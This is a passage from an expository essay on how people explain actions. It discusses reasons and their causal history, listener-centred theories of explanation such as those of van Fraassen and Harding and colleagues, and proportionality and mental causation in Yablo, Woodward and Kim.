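Conversely, something can influence an action without making it sensible. In an example from Knobe and Malle, Jessie punishes her son, and one could say that she did it because he broke the window or because she is a tyrant. Jessie may well have thought that she should punish him because he broke the window, but hardly because she was a tyrant. Her character may still have made the difference, if a gentler parent would not have punished him.

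Bertram Malle calls factors like Jessie's tyranny the causal history of reasons. These factors, which include personality, upbringing, culture and unconscious motives, help to produce the reasons on which a person acts. According to Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, people who give a reason for an action assume that the agent was aware of the reason and that the action follows sensibly from it. They make neither assumption when they give the reason's causal history. It makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room, but that she didn't know he had helped. But one can say that Kim didn't vote because she is lazy without implying that Kim thought about her laziness.

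Older research in social psychology divided explanations into those that cite the person and those that cite the situation. Malle and colleagues point out that this division doesn't separate explanations that give a reason from those that don't. For example, someone might have yelled at a boy "because he broke the window" or "because it was so hot outside". Both explanations cite the situation, but only the first gives a reason.

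Malle and colleagues counted the reasons and causal history factors in more than 8,000 explanations that more than 1,300 people gave in their own words, across nine studies. People gave relatively more reasons and less causal history when explaining their own actions than when explaining someone else's, with a standardised effect of 0.69. In the first study, people gave an average of 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal history factors for each of their own intentional actions, against 0.70 and 1.14 for other people's. The reasons people gave for their own actions also included relatively more beliefs and fewer desires, with an effect of 0.40.

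These differences arise partly because people normally have some idea of what they were thinking, whereas an observer has to work it out. A desire is often easier to guess than a belief, because it shows in what the person is doing or follows from custom, while beliefs tend to concern details of the situation as the person saw it.

People's motives also affect how they explain behaviour. In one study, strangers listened to a recording of someone's story and then explained that person's actions. Those asked to make the person look good gave 1.81 reasons per action, compared with 1.04 from the other strangers and 1.79 from people explaining their own actions. The difference between the two groups of strangers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The strangers asked to make the person look good knew no more than the others, so they seem to have guessed more. They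 gave 13 reasons with a phrase such as "I guess" or "maybe", compared with 4 from the other strangers.

The choice between reasons and causal history thus depends partly on who is speaking and what impression they want to give, but these don't change what caused the action. If one friend of Jessie's mentions the window and another mentions her temper, they may still agree about how much difference each made.

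### Making sense of strange behaviour

People also usually respond to baffling behaviour by giving reasons for it. Earlier theories predicted that they would explain strange actions by personality traits instead. To test this, Korman asked people to make sense of sentences such as one about a woman who put on flip-flops because she wanted to improve her cattle-herding skills. One person suggested that flip-flops would force the woman to watch her surroundings and take each step carefully. Across four studies, people gave about as many reasons as earlier participants had given for ordinary actions (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations). In the three studies with written answers, they mentioned fewer traits than the earlier participants had.

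Korman's explanation is that causal history explanations rely on generalisations. "He is a firefighter" explains why a man rescued a cat because firefighters tend to do such things, but people don't know of a type of person who tends to herd cattle in flip-flops. A reason concerns a particular agent on a particular occasion, so people can construct one by imagining what could lead them to do the same. These findings are good evidence that people want behaviour to make sense, but not that the reasons they construct are true. The studies could not test that, because the woman they described was fictional.

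A reason can be a belief or a desire. Korman compares a desire to a destination, because it gives the goal, and a belief to a map, because it shows how the action is supposed to reach that goal. For a familiar action, either one implies the other. If a man takes chicken soup to his sick grandmother, it makes little difference whether we cite his wish to make her feel better or his belief that the soup would do so.

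Korman therefore looked at actions in which either the means or the goal was unclear. The 79 participants read eight sentences and added whatever would help each one make sense. Four described odd ways of reaching a goal, as when a woman straps on her cross-country skis because the supermarket is about to close. The other four contained goals that clashed, as when a man hangs up on his sister because he wants her to know how much he loves her.

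| Type of sentence | Beliefs added per sentence | Desires added per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Odd way of reaching a goal | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Clashing goals | 0.59 | 0.71 |

People explained the skis mainly with beliefs, perhaps that snow had blocked the roads. A natural explanation for the telephone call is a new desire, such as wanting to show the sister some tough love. This result needs repeating with more sentences. People added more desires and fewer beliefs when the goals in a sentence clashed more, but the unusualness of the method did not predict either number.

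This pattern fits informativity better than causal relevance. The woman would not have put on her skis if she had lacked either the desire to reach the shop or the belief that skis would get her there, so the two are equally relevant as causes. People supplied the one that the sentence had left unclear. However, a measure of causal relevance that favours unusual causes could give the same answer, because people often want to reach a shop before it closes but rarely think of using skis to get there.

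### Changing someone's mind

If an action requires both a belief and a desire, explaining why someone acted can take more reasons than explaining why someone did not. Jern and colleagues find this pattern in a 1984 study by Leddo, Abelson and Gross. Participants who were asked why John chose Dartmouth College rated two reasons together, that he wanted a prestigious college and that Dartmouth offered a good course in his subject, as more probable than the first reason alone. Jern and colleagues suggest that people made this apparent conjunction fallacy because the second reason adds rational support, as prestige alone would not lead John to choose Dartmouth over its rivals. When the question was why John did not stop at an Italian restaurant, people no longer preferred two reasons to one. A single reason, such as not being hungry, is enough to explain this without adding that he dislikes Italian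 food.

Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024), in *How to Change a Mind*, tested whether people use this structure to influence what others do. Suppose that

action = belief and desire

Someone who wants to produce the action must then create both the belief and the desire, whereas someone who wants to prevent it need only remove one. In one of their animated stories, a monkey likes grapes but loves bananas, and the task is to make it either go to a chair or leave it. To get the monkey to go there, one can put grapes on the chair, so that it believes grapes are there, and remove the bananas from a basket elsewhere, so that it wants the grapes. To make it leave, one can take the grapes off the chair or put bananas in the basket. Participants chose between a character who always said they had to do both things and another who said one was enough. The table shows how often they chose to do both.

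| Participants | To produce the action | To prevent the action |
|---|---|---|
| 80 adults | 89% | 53% |
| 42 children aged 8–10 | 94% | 63% |
| 42 children aged 5–7 | 78% | 74% |

Adults and older children were much more willing to rely on a single change when they wanted to prevent an action, though they still chose to make both changes slightly more than half the time. Wu and colleagues consider this reasonable if each change is easy to make and might not work. Adults also trusted some single changes more than others. They chose both changes 64 percent of the time when the alternative was to change only the belief, but 42 percent of the time when it was to change only the desire. Putting bananas in the basket gives the monkey somewhere else to go, while removing the grapes only takes away its reason to stay.

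The youngest children made almost no distinction between producing and preventing an action. Wu and colleagues then gave another 42 children of the same age the simpler task of predicting whether a proposed change would work. These children expected that changing either the belief or the desire would work better for preventing an action than for producing one. But they did not expect that changing both would produce the action more often than changing only one. They may have had trouble imagining two changes in the same mind at once.

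Wu and colleagues argue that planning of this kind is a stronger test than prediction. Someone could learn to predict behaviour from the usual order of events, as one can predict a storm from a barometer, but choosing an intervention requires knowing what depends on what. The argument is sound, but the experiment tests it imperfectly. Participants changed the monkey's mind by moving food, and the monkey's beliefs about the food were always true. Someone who thought only that monkeys go to the best food available would make the same choices without considering beliefs. A stricter test would change the monkey's belief without moving the food, for example by misleading the monkey about what is on the chair.

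Even a stricter test would not show what kind of cause people take a belief to be. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, uses the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between dependence and production. One event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other, and one event produces another if it brings the other about. Curry's niece freely tells her mother that she has done something wrong, because she believes that her mother loves her unconditionally. She would not have confessed without that belief, so the confession depends on it. For the belief to produce the confession, it would also have to be a working part of the mechanism that generated the confession. Curry finds no good evidence that people ordinarily think of beliefs in this way. He prefers the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view that to have a belief is to be disposed to act, think and feel in a certain pattern.

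The choices Wu and colleagues observed require only dependence, and so does causal relevance. Their results therefore suggest that people treat beliefs and desires as making a difference to action, but do not support the further claim about production that Curry attributes to most readers of Davidson.

Backup motives are a harder case for Curry. If Ruth would have visited her aunt out of kindness anyway, her visit does not depend on her hope of a legacy, but the hope may still seem to have produced it. A follower of Ryle could reply that other things still depend on the hope, such as whether she brings up the will over tea. The monkey had no backup motive, so Wu and colleagues' experiments do not show how people would judge such a case.

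## Does relevance depend on what the listener needs?

Whether Ruth's visit depended on her hope of a legacy seems to be a fact about Ruth, whoever asks. Whether the hope is relevant to a particular question is less clear. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) argues in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* that an explanation answers a "why" question, and that the context in which someone asks it determines what is relevant. If he is right, a cause may be only one of several things that a listener can reasonably want.

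### Questions with a contrast

Van Fraassen divides a "why" question into three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained, such as that Adam ate the apple. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. The relevance relation is the sort of reason the questioner wants, such as a motive or the events leading up to it.

People often stress a word to show which contrast they mean. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the *apple*?" wants to know why he didn't eat a pear, and can be told that Eve offered him an apple. Someone who asks "Why did Adam *eat* the apple?" wants to know why he didn't refuse it, so the answer should give his motives. Harding and colleagues note that stressing "Adam" raises the question of why he, rather than someone else, ate it.

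Relevance can depend on the contrast a listener has in mind and still be a factual matter. Suppose Ruth visits her aunt, believing that her aunt is too deaf to use the telephone. Without this belief she would have telephoned, but she would still have got in touch, because she hoped for a legacy. A listener who wonders why she didn't just telephone should therefore hear about the deafness, and one who wonders why she didn't ignore her aunt should hear about the legacy. Once we know the contrast, we can find the relevant belief by asking what would have happened without each one. Harding and colleagues report that the philosopher James Woodward, who analyses causes in terms of interventions, thinks context only fixes the contrast, and that the listener makes no further difference to how good an explanation is.

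Van Fraassen gives context a larger role. He imagines someone asking why he got up at seven. If the questioner wants to know what events led up to it, he can answer "because I was woken up by the clatter the milkman made". If the questioner wants a motive, he would say that he had no real reason and got up from habit. He might still mention the milkman, but he would not introduce him with "because".

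On this theory, using "because" does not assert causation. "Adam ate the apple rather than the pear because Eve offered him an apple" is true if he ate the apple, did not eat the pear, and Eve offered him an apple. "Because" only indicates that her offer is the sort of reason the questioner wanted. Van Fraassen concludes that explanations contain the same kind of information as descriptions and differ only in answering a particular request.

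Van Fraassen ranks answers by how probable they are, how far they favour the topic over its alternatives, and whether a better answer makes them irrelevant. An answer can favour the topic without making it more probable. Suppose ten outcomes each have a probability of 9.9 percent and 990 others share the remaining 1 percent. An answer then lowers the probability of one of the ten to 9 percent and spreads the rest equally over the other 999 outcomes, at less than 0.1 percent each. That outcome is now slightly less probable than before, but far more probable than any other. Schupbach and Sprenger's measure of explanatory power would give the answer a negative score, while van Fraassen would count it as favouring the outcome. He has less confidence in this part of his theory and doubts that a single formula could combine the three considerations.

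### Does anything go?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that the theory places no limits on the relevance relation. They ask why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year, an example that Lloyd and Anderson (1993) discuss in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*. If the relevance relation is the influence of the stars, a true description of the planets' positions is a relevant answer. In this way almost anything could explain almost anything. Kitcher and Salmon argue that van Fraassen can avoid this result only by accepting that theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting what we observe, a claim he denies.

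Lloyd and Anderson reply that this objection misreads van Fraassen. They quote his statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". On their reading, context only selects among the factors that accepted science counts as relevant, so van Fraassen would reject the astrological question too. They add that his critics also rely on current science when they dismiss astrology, since nobody has another way to tell which relations are objective. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, likewise argues that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstand the role of context.

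The reply deals with the planets example but not with Ruth's. Suppose someone asks for Ruth's motive. She does want to cheer her aunt up, that wish is a motive, and no science excludes such wishes as causes of visits. So by van Fraassen's definition, it seems true that Ruth visited because she wanted to cheer her aunt up, although she went for the sake of the will. He does allow for stricter requests, such as one for a motive strong enough to account for a murder, so the questioner could ask for the motive that actually moved Ruth. But that request would include what Davidson thought the word "because" adds. Van Fraassen's theory describes how context selects a kind of reason, but not which reason of that kind the person acted on.

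The philosopher Michael Strevens regards context as a distraction. In a passage that Harding and colleagues quote, he says philosophers must learn to see past scientists' ways of communicating to the explanatory facts themselves. They may study those ways of communicating, but only as an astronomer might study atmospheric distortion, to see the stars more clearly. On this view, the explanatory fact about Ruth is whatever moved her, and what a friend chooses to say about it belongs to the study of conversation.

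### Choosing among true answers

Harding and colleagues propose a "communication-first" account of explanation. They suggest that much of what philosophers have said about explanation itself can be accounted for by how people communicate explanations. Unlike van Fraassen, they hold that "E because C" is true only if C was an actual cause of E, and they leave open which definition of an actual cause to use. Causal dependence is therefore part of what "because" means in their account. The listener's needs determine only which of the true "because" statements a speaker should choose.

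The account has three steps:

- A literal listener who hears "E because C" rules out every possibility in which C did not cause E. The relative probabilities of the remaining possibilities stay the same.
- The speaker works out what this listener would do after hearing each true statement. She chooses the one with the best expected result for him, minus the cost of saying and understanding it.
- A more sophisticated listener knows that the speaker chooses in this way, so he also learns from what she leaves out.

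The value of an explanation is then

goodness = listener's expected reward after hearing it − expected reward without it

Suppose the speeding driver was late for a meeting and did not know the limit, and that either being on time or knowing the limit would have made her drive more slowly. A road engineer knows both facts but not which of them mattered. He thinks it equally likely that she sped because of her lateness alone, her ignorance alone, or both together. Putting up a sign is worth 1 to him if her ignorance was a cause and −3 if it was not, while doing nothing is worth 0. Without an explanation, the sign has an expected value of (1 + 1 − 3)/3, or about −0.33, so he does nothing.

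| The speaker says she sped because … | Possibilities left | Information gain (bits) | Expected value of a sign | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she did not know the limit | ignorance alone, or both | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| she was late | lateness alone, or both | 0.58 | −1 | 0 |

Both statements are true and equally informative, and both cite something without which she would not have sped. But only the statement about the limit leads the engineer to the right decision, which is to put up the sign. If the listener were the driver's manager, who could move the meeting but not put up signs, the statement that she was late would be more useful.

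Harding and colleagues argue that several familiar virtues of explanations follow from this account. Speakers usually leave out causes the listener already knows, because mentioning them seldom improves the listener's decisions, but there are exceptions. For example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause but wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. If a friend says "because you were late", she cites a cause Bob already knew about. But she would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so Bob can apologise for his lateness and avoid drawing attention to the birthday. Halpern and Pearl's definition requires an explanation to cite something new to the listener, so it excludes this answer.

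How brief an explanation should be also depends on whether more detail would help the listener enough to justify the extra words. If two flatmates have drunk Bob's milk and he wants to know whom to confront, naming both is worth the added length. If his decision depends on only one cause, a longer answer takes more effort without helping him decide.

The account also reinterprets Hanson's example of a road death, which a physician puts down to haemorrhage and a barrister to negligence. Van Fraassen took the example to show that explanations have no common core. Harding and colleagues reply that all the speakers cite parts of the same causal story, and that we guess from their professions what their listeners have to decide. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's injuries would not help.

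A speaker often doesn't know what the listener has to decide. In that case, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener may want to control similar outcomes in future. They imagine a game in which the listener picks one factor, the situation occurs again with its background conditions drawn at random, and the listener wins a point if changing that factor would change the outcome. The chance of winning equals the plain difference the factor makes, at least in the simple cases they consider. The plain difference reproduces the pattern Icard and colleagues found, in which people prefer the unusual cause when the outcome needs both causes and the usual one otherwise. However, it still cannot explain how people rate a single cause.

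Listeners seem to draw conclusions from a speaker's choice of cause. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, describe Suzy, who has to pass both anatomy and physiology to enter medical school and is weak in one of them. When she says she got in because she passed anatomy, a listener would naturally infer that anatomy was her weak subject. In two experiments, people who knew either how the causes combined or which cause was unusual inferred the other from the explanation.

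All this assumes that the speaker already knows the causes. Ruth's friend can use the account to decide which of her operative motives to mention, but not to find out which motives were operative. The account also doesn't settle whether reasons are causes. Harding and colleagues say that "because" typically expresses causal dependence, and that their method would work for any other kind of dependence that a structural model can represent. Someone who explains actions by their purposes could perhaps adopt the account by replacing causes with purposes.

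### Two switches and a teammate

*Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues) tested whether people choose explanations that help a listener intervene. Its 590 participants took part in an imaginary game show in teams of two. A blue switch had an 80 percent chance of turning on, and an orange switch had a 20 percent chance. In some versions a point depended on both switches being on, and in others one was enough. Some teams were trying to win points and others to avoid losing them.

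In the round to be explained, both switches came on. The teammate, who could influence one switch in the next round, knew the rules but not which switch was more likely to come on. She asked why the team had won or lost the point. Participants could answer that it was because the blue switch came on or because the orange one did, or say that both explanations were equally good.

Kirfel and colleagues also varied what the teammate could do. The table gives her percentage chance of success for each switch she could act on, orange or blue.

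| Situation | Set the switch by hand (orange / blue) | Shift its chance by 20 points (orange / blue) | Set its chance to 90% or 10% (orange / blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning needs both switches on | 80 / 20 | 32 / 20 | 72 / 18 |
| Losing needs both switches on | 100 / 100 | 100 / 88 | 92 / 98 |
| Winning needs either switch on | 100 / 100 | 88 / 100 | 98 / 92 |
| Losing needs either switch on | 20 / 80 | 20 / 32 | 18 / 72 |

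Kirfel and colleagues found that people's answers depended on the team's goal and on what the teammate could do, and that people tended to cite the switch that was better to act on. Their answers would not depend on the goal or the teammate's abilities if they considered only how usual each switch was and whether the point needed both.

Three models predicted how often people would choose each answer. The correlation with people's actual choices was 0.47 for the model based on accuracy alone, 0.61 for usefulness alone and 0.81 for the two combined. The combined model weighted usefulness at 0.84 and accuracy at 0.16. Kirfel and colleagues call usefulness "relevance", which is easy to confuse with causal relevance. They also use "accuracy" in a special sense, in which the accurate answer is that both explanations are equally good because both switches were causes, even though citing either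 switch alone would still be true.

People chose "equally good" more often when explaining than when deciding which switch they would act on themselves. In one version, acting on the blue switch gave a 72 percent chance of avoiding a loss, compared with 18 percent for the orange one. Most participants would have acted on the blue switch, but the most common answer to the teammate was that both explanations were equally good. Many people were apparently reluctant to single out one of two equal causes just because mentioning it would be useful.

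Both switches were causes in every version, so participants could not cite something useful that had made no difference to the point. The experiment therefore shows that usefulness affects which cause people cite, not that it can replace causation. Participants had also just decided which switch they would act on, which may have encouraged them to think about interventions when they explained.

Usefulness matters more obviously when people explain how to do something. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to write directions to hidden treasure on 24 maps, and scored the directions by simulating a listener who followed them. Other people rated the higher-scoring directions as more helpful and took shorter routes when using them. But "the treasure is in the top-left corner" can help a listener without explaining why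 anyone did anything. An answer to a "why" question must also have some connection with what happened.

### Correcting the listener's beliefs

A listener may also ask "why?" because he has a false belief. In *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied such questions about someone's actions. In their example, Alice is taking Bob to buy a snack when he asks, "Wait, why are we going this way?" Her reason may be that she needs cash, that a shop is closed, or that a parade has blocked the main street. The model assumes that Bob expects her to take the shortest route, so his surprise shows that he is wrong about something. Alice works out what he probably believes from the turn he questioned and the earlier turns he did not. She then chooses true statements that would make her route less surprising to him, now and later.

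The model penalizes each statement and adds an extra penalty for telling Bob something he already knows, which might seem condescending. In an experiment with 100 participants and 15 scenarios, its predictions had a squared correlation of 0.88 with the statements people chose. This fell to 0.51 without the extra penalty and to 0.81 when Alice ignored Bob's future surprise. Leaving out her reasoning about what Bob already believed reduced it only to 0.86. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people avoid redundancy, but weaker evidence that they work out a listener's particular mistake from his earlier silence.

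In one scenario, Alice is walking to a cash machine because she needs cash and the bank is closed. Those two facts answer Bob's question, but people also tended to mention that the main street was closed. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to Alice's route back, which would otherwise have surprised Bob. People apparently explained a later part of the walk as well as the step he had asked about. This fits the idea that they were trying to help him, although they may have thought he was asking about the whole trip.

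The model has no separate requirement that an explanation cite a cause. Such a requirement would be redundant, because the model assumes that Alice plans her route around the facts, so a fact can make a turn less surprising only if it would change the best route. The town has no facts like Ann's boots, which are evidence that she took an umbrella but not a cause of it. Participants might have rejected a fact of this kind as an explanation even if it removed Bob's surprise, but the experiment could not test this.

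Machino, Shprints and colleagues (2024), in *Listener Knowledge Structures Commonsense Explanation*, varied what the listener already knew about an event with several contributing causes. In their model, the speaker chooses the statement that brings the listener's beliefs about why the event happened closest to her own. They report that the model predicted well which cause people considered the best explanation. Here again, the listener's knowledge determined which of the contributing causes to mention, but not which causes contributed.

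### Sparing the listener regret

People give explanations even when the listener can do nothing with them. In *Empathy in Explanation*, Collins, Chandra and colleagues (2025) asked participants to imagine being a doctor whose patient wants to know what caused his fatal disease. The possible causes were a virus and heavy drinking in his youth. The patient had only days to live and had given up alcohol long before, so no explanation could affect what he did next. Some patients were at ease with their past choices, while others were insecure and prone to regret.

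Of the 125 people recruited, 100 passed a test of whether they understood the causes. About half said they had considered the patient's temperament. Collins and colleagues call these participants "tactful" and the others "candid". Tactful participants mentioned both the virus result and whether the drinking had been excessive in 57 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for candid participants. When an insecure patient had both the virus and a history of heavy drinking, the tactful group tended to mention only the virus.

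A model that included regret had a squared correlation of 0.84 with tactful participants' answers, compared with 0.58 without regret. Including regret made no difference for candid participants. Both groups also seemed to care whether the patient ended up with true beliefs about the two possible causes, since leaving this out of the model reduced the squared correlation to 0.62 for the tactful group and 0.53 for the candid group.

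The effect was weaker when Collins and colleagues repeated the study with milk instead of alcohol. The squared correlation for tactful participants was 0.76 when the model included regret and 0.70 when it did not, and the weight on regret narrowly missed statistical significance. People may not expect patients to feel much regret about drinking milk. Participants in the original study also gave similar answers whether the disease required both causes or only one. Collins and colleagues suspect that many did not fully understand the difference.

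The study is a problem for any theory on which an explanation is good only because it helps the listener act. Widening the theory to include the listener's feelings and wish to understand seems reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any choice of words meets some need. The doctor who tactfully stays silent also seems to distinguish what caused the disease from what it is kind to say, since she presumably doesn't think drinking was any less of a cause in patients who would regret it.

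### Telling the two views apart

Causal relevance could be an independent standard, by which an explanation is better if what it cites made more difference to the action, whoever is listening. Alternatively, it could be something cooperative speakers usually provide because most listeners need to know causes to predict or influence behaviour. Harding and colleagues draw on both views. They hold that a "because" statement is true only if it cites a cause, but that some true statements are better than others because they are more useful.

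Models of how people choose causal words also have two stages. *Causation, Meaning, and Communication* (Beller and Gerstenberg, 2025) presents a model that first simulates what would have happened otherwise, to determine how a possible cause made a difference. The model then uses the result to predict whether a speaker will say "caused", "enabled", "affected" or "made no difference". Teo and colleagues' model of the farmer and the wizard also needed both stages. These models support the view that speakers consider both causes and listeners, but they do not show that judgements of causal relevance are independent of the listener.

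One could test this by asking people to choose what to tell the engineer or the manager about the speeding driver, and to rate how much her lateness and her ignorance each contributed to her speeding. If causal relevance is a separate standard, the choice should change with the listener while the ratings stay the same. If it only reflects what is useful to say, both should change. Kirfel and colleagues asked people only which explanation they would give, so their results fit either prediction.

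Another test could use statements that are useful but cite no cause. Suppose Ruth visited her aunt for the sake of the will but would otherwise have gone out of kindness. Her aunt has now signed the will and wonders whether the visits will continue. The most useful thing a friend could tell her is that Ruth also wants to cheer her up and would have come anyway. If people consider this helpful but deny that it is why Ruth came, cooperation alone cannot account for their idea of an explanation. Harding and colleagues' account requires "because" to cite an actual cause, so it predicts this distinction. Van Fraassen's theory predicts it only if the aunt is already asking for the motive that moved Ruth.

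Explaining to oneself is a harder test for the communicative view. On the bus home, Ruth may wonder why she went, with nobody to inform or impress. If a flattering motive doesn't satisfy her and she looks for the one that made the difference, it is hard to call this politeness to a listener. But she could be her own listener, since she will have to decide whether to visit again. A stricter test would remove future decisions too, for example by asking someone to work out privately why a great-grandparent emigrated. A defender of the communicative view could still say that people carry over habits from conversation, but this would explain where the standard came from while accepting that people apply it when they are alone.

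Of the existing experiments, the treasure game comes closest to this test. Ying and colleagues did not specify a listener, and causal relevance predicted people's rankings better than informativity did for either of the listeners they modelled. But they asked participants which description they would be most likely to "give", and because people usually give descriptions to someone, participants may have had a listener in mind.

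## Can more true detail make an explanation worse?

An explanation can cite the right cause and still describe it badly. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet patch and pecks. "Because it was scarlet" is true and more informative than "because it was red", but "red" seems the better explanation, since Sophie would have pecked just as readily at crimson. James Woodward, who discusses the example in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), points out that an explanation can also be too vague. "Because it was coloured" is a poor explanation, since Sophie would have ignored a blue patch.

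Suppose the trainers use eight colours in four shades each, all equally often. For a listener who hasn't seen the patch, "red" carries 3 bits of information and "scarlet" carries 5. A listener who knows about the training and saw Sophie peck has already worked out that the patch was red. "Scarlet" still gives this listener 2 bits, but those bits don't help explain the peck.

Citing "scarlet" violates proportionality, the requirement that a cited cause contain enough detail to account for the effect and no more. Yablo defines proportionality with a test in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*. One possible cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. Being red screens off being scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a red patch that wasn't scarlet. Being coloured does not screen off being red, because she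 would not have pecked at a blue patch. A proportional cause screens off every more detailed version of itself and is not screened off by any less detailed version.

Yablo's test works only if we imagine a small change, from scarlet to another shade of red. Sophie would still peck, so being scarlet has a causal necessity of zero. If we instead replaced the scarlet patch with one of the other 31 at random, she would peck 3 times in 31, and the causal necessity of being scarlet would be 0.90.

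Yablo denies that the scarlet colour caused the peck. Many philosophers find this too strong. Woodward cites an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, who imagine a quantity Y that equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X is 3, it seems true that this caused Y to be 6, even though an X of 22 would also have made Y equal 6. Rubenstein (2024), in *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, notes that others treat proportionality as a mark of a good explanation, or only of an appropriate thing to say.

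Woodward thinks proportionality comes in degrees and improves a causal claim, but that a claim can be true without it. He considers "scarlet" a poor answer because it omits that Sophie would also peck at other reds. A complete list of her responses to all 32 shades would omit nothing, though it is far more detailed than "red". So for Woodward, extra detail is not harmful in itself, but it is when it hides what the effect depends on.

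### Does the brain leave a desire anything to do?

Suppose Ruth pours a glass of water because she wants a drink. A neuroscientist with perfect instruments could describe the state of every neuron involved, which would be far more informative. But Ruth would have poured the water even if a few neurons had fired slightly differently, so long as she still wanted a drink.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim worried that the brain state leaves no causal role for the desire. His exclusion argument assumes that any physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of Ruth's hand therefore has a sufficient cause in her brain. If her desire is distinct from that brain state, it is either a second sufficient cause, like a second marksman's bullet, or not a cause at all. It is hard to believe that every action has two sufficient causes, so the desire seems not to cause the movement.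 That would undermine Davidson's claim that reasons cause actions.

Yablo illustrates the reasoning with a boy in Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*, who stands in a cupola at dawn and imagines that he is commanding the town to wake. The cogwheels already guarantee that the courthouse clock will strike, so his command contributes nothing. But by the same principle, his decision to point his finger contributes nothing, because the state of his body already guarantees that the finger will point.

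Kim's remedy was to identify mental states with physical ones where possible. This is difficult if creatures with very different brains can all want a drink. Yablo also complains that it avoids the original problem of how a mental state distinct from any physical state could have physical effects. He proposes that Ruth's desire is related to her brain state as red is to scarlet. The patch's being scarlet was enough to make Sophie peck, but its redness still made a difference. Being red is part of being scarlet, so the two don't compete. Proportionality then favours the desire, because Ruth would still have poured the water if different neurons had realised her desire.

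The analogy may not hold. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that the relation between mind and brain lacks several features of the relation between red and its shades. For example, a patch cannot be both scarlet and crimson all over, but the physical states that realise a mental state need not exclude one another. Rubenstein adds that proportionality does not answer every version of Kim's argument. Even if the brain state is too detailed to be the cause of Ruth's action, it is still sufficient for the action, and Kim could say that this alone makes the desire redundant. Yablo therefore needs the claim that the desire and the brain state don't compete, which rests on the analogy.

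Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit concede more to Kim. They accept that it is the neural state that produces the movement, but hold that the desire can still explain it. Suppose a sealed flask cracks when the water in it boils. One fast molecule breaks the glass. The boiling gives the glass no extra push, but it ensures that some molecule will hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that cites the boiling a program explanation, because a computer program similarly ensures that some suitable electronic process will occur. Ruth's desire ensures that some suitable neural process will move her hand. Someone who knows only which neurons fired would miss the fact that others would have produced the same movement.

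Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, argues that Jackson and Pettit's two kinds of explanation are really one kind, used to explain slightly different facts. The boiling explains why the flask cracked instead of staying whole, and the molecule explains why it cracked at that spot and not another. Ruth's desire explains why she poured some water instead of sitting down, while the details of her neurons explain the exact path of her hand. This seems the simplest response to the worry about explanation, because it assumes only that "why" questions involve a contrast. It does not settle whether the desire produces the movement, which Kim also doubted.

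### How what a belief is about can matter

Another version of the problem concerns the content of mental states, or what they are about. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers and taps seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. Ruth's double on Twin Earth wants that liquid, not water, but reaches for the glass in exactly the same way. Kim asks how facts that are "spatially and temporally remote" from a person can help explain what she is doing now.

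Fred Dretske's answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguishes what triggers a movement from what set up the connection that the trigger relies on. When a room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and turns on the heating. The cooling is the trigger, but the strip controls the heating rather than the garage door because someone wired it that way. In animals, learning can set up the connection. Suppose a certain state of Sophie's brain occurs when she sees red. Her trainers reward her for pecking at red things, so this state comes to control her pecking. Its physical properties explain how it now moves her beak, but it came to control her pecking because it indicates red.

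Critics reply that this makes content relevant only to Sophie's past. An exact duplicate of Sophie that came into existence by chance this morning would also peck at the patch, though it had never learned anything. Dretske can answer that the duplicate's pecking would need a different explanation. But his account still explains why Sophie is disposed to peck at red, not what difference the content makes now that her brain is as it is.

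Yablo has to deal with the same worry, because proportionality seems to support it. Ruth's inner state would have moved her hand whether or not it was about water. He replies that the principle compares a cause only with more and less detailed versions of itself. Ruth's inner state need not be a less detailed version of her desire for water, because the desire could exist with a different inner state. A principle on which a cause had to screen off every rival, and no rival could screen it off, would leave hardly any causes. If each candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other, Yablo calculates a 56 percent chance that none of two candidates survives and a 98 percent chance that none of five does. (The figure for two should be 50 percent, because at most one can survive, but this doesn't affect his point.)

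He also describes cases in which content provides the right amount of detail. Yablo gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. He could think of himself as being there in countless ways, and the only manageable description of what they have in common is that they are all beliefs about Paris. In another example, from Timothy Williamson, someone keeps digging because he knows that a mine contains gold. A true belief alone might not have kept him digging, because if he had inferred it from a mistake about where the gold was, he would probably have discovered the mistake and given up. So "he knows" explains his persistence better than "he believes", although it describes more than what is in his head.

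### Removing what made no difference

Michael Strevens turns the idea of proportionality into a procedure. He starts with a causal account detailed enough to guarantee the event, then removes a detail or makes it less exact. If the remaining account still guarantees the event, the detail made no difference and can be left out. He repeats this until any further cut would lose the guarantee. In the case of Ruth's glass of water, the procedure replaces the exact state of each neuron with a wide range of states that would have had the same result.

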